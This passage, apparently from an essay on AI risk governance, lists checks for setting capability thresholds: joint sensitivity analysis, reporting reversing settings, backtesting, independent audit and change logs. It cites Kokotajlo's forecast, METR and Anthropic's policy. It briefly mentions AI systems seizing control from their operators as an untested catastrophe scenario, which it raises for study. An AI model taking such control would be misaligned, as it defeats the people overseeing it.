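3. Vary all the parameters together. Changing one at a time can hide a bad combination. In Kokotajlo's uplift formula, suppose the present uplift could be anywhere from 1.04 to 4, the doubling time 3.5 to 5 months, and the required uplift 20 to 32. Changing one number at a time gives dates from 13 to 44 months away, while changing all three gives 9 to 48. Korinek and colleagues found their hardest case for compensating workers only by changing several inputs at once. The ranges are still somebody's choice, as Pindyck objected, so they need reasons as well.

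4. Report the settings that reverse the conclusion. This catches reassuring tests whose range is too narrow to change anything, like the RE-Bench ceilings that all lay above the human score. In the uplift formula, automated coding is more than three years away if AI currently makes programmers less than 13% faster, with the other two numbers at Kokotajlo's medians. An earlier METR study found a speed-up of 4% to 20%, which METR thought was too low. A reader can now see that the forecast depends heavily on whether METR was right about that.

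5. Test against past data, preferably data that nobody used to choose the numbers. This catches models that contradict what is already known. When titotal ran the *AI 2027* model backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of how much AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms was between 3% and 30%.

6. Let someone without a stake set the level, or at least audit it. An outsider can notice errors that nobody inside wanted to find, such as the miscounted reply that METR found in Anthropic's survey. The auditor needs access to the underlying data and the right to publish. The trigger for the audit should also be out of the company's hands. Under its current policy, Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if the company itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated R&D. Since April 2026, however, the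 Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, has been able to request a review at any time.

7. Log each change with its reason. A log reveals drift, in which a series of small changes, each of them defensible, adds up to a much weaker policy. Anthropic keeps one of the better logs, but its entry for the February 2026 rewrite, the largest change of all, is two sentences long and refers readers to an announcement that doesn't mention the loss of the entry-level threshold. A more useful entry would apply both the old wording and the new to the company's latest model. If only the old wording would have required action, the company should have to explain why that is acceptable.

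A small organisation may not have the resources for all seven checks. The fourth is probably the most useful for the effort, since it takes an afternoon with a working model and shows readers which assumption to argue about.

### When there is no catastrophe to test against

Only the fifth check compares a threshold with past events. Sahm could compare hers with seven recessions, but no AI system has ever taken control from its operators on a catastrophic scale, and no country has gone through a permanent collapse in wages caused by automation. The other six checks can show that people chose a threshold openly and consistently, but a threshold chosen that way can still be wrong by a factor of ten.

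Forecasters can test some of the earlier steps, for example by comparing the predicted pace of AI progress with the actual pace, or by counting how many planted attacks human reviewers catch. Each successful test makes that part of the pathway more credible, but the last steps, from a serious incident to an irreversible disaster, remain untested.

Even after a threshold takes effect, experience may reveal little about whether it was set at the right level. If a company adds safeguards at a certain level of capability and no catastrophe follows, the safeguards may have prevented one, or there may have been no danger at that level. A company that wants to raise the threshold will favour the second explanation, and its critics will favour the first. Evidence such as a record of dangerous attempts that the safeguards blocked could help show which is right. A company should decide what to record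 before the threshold takes effect, for the same reason that it should write down the threshold before testing its model.
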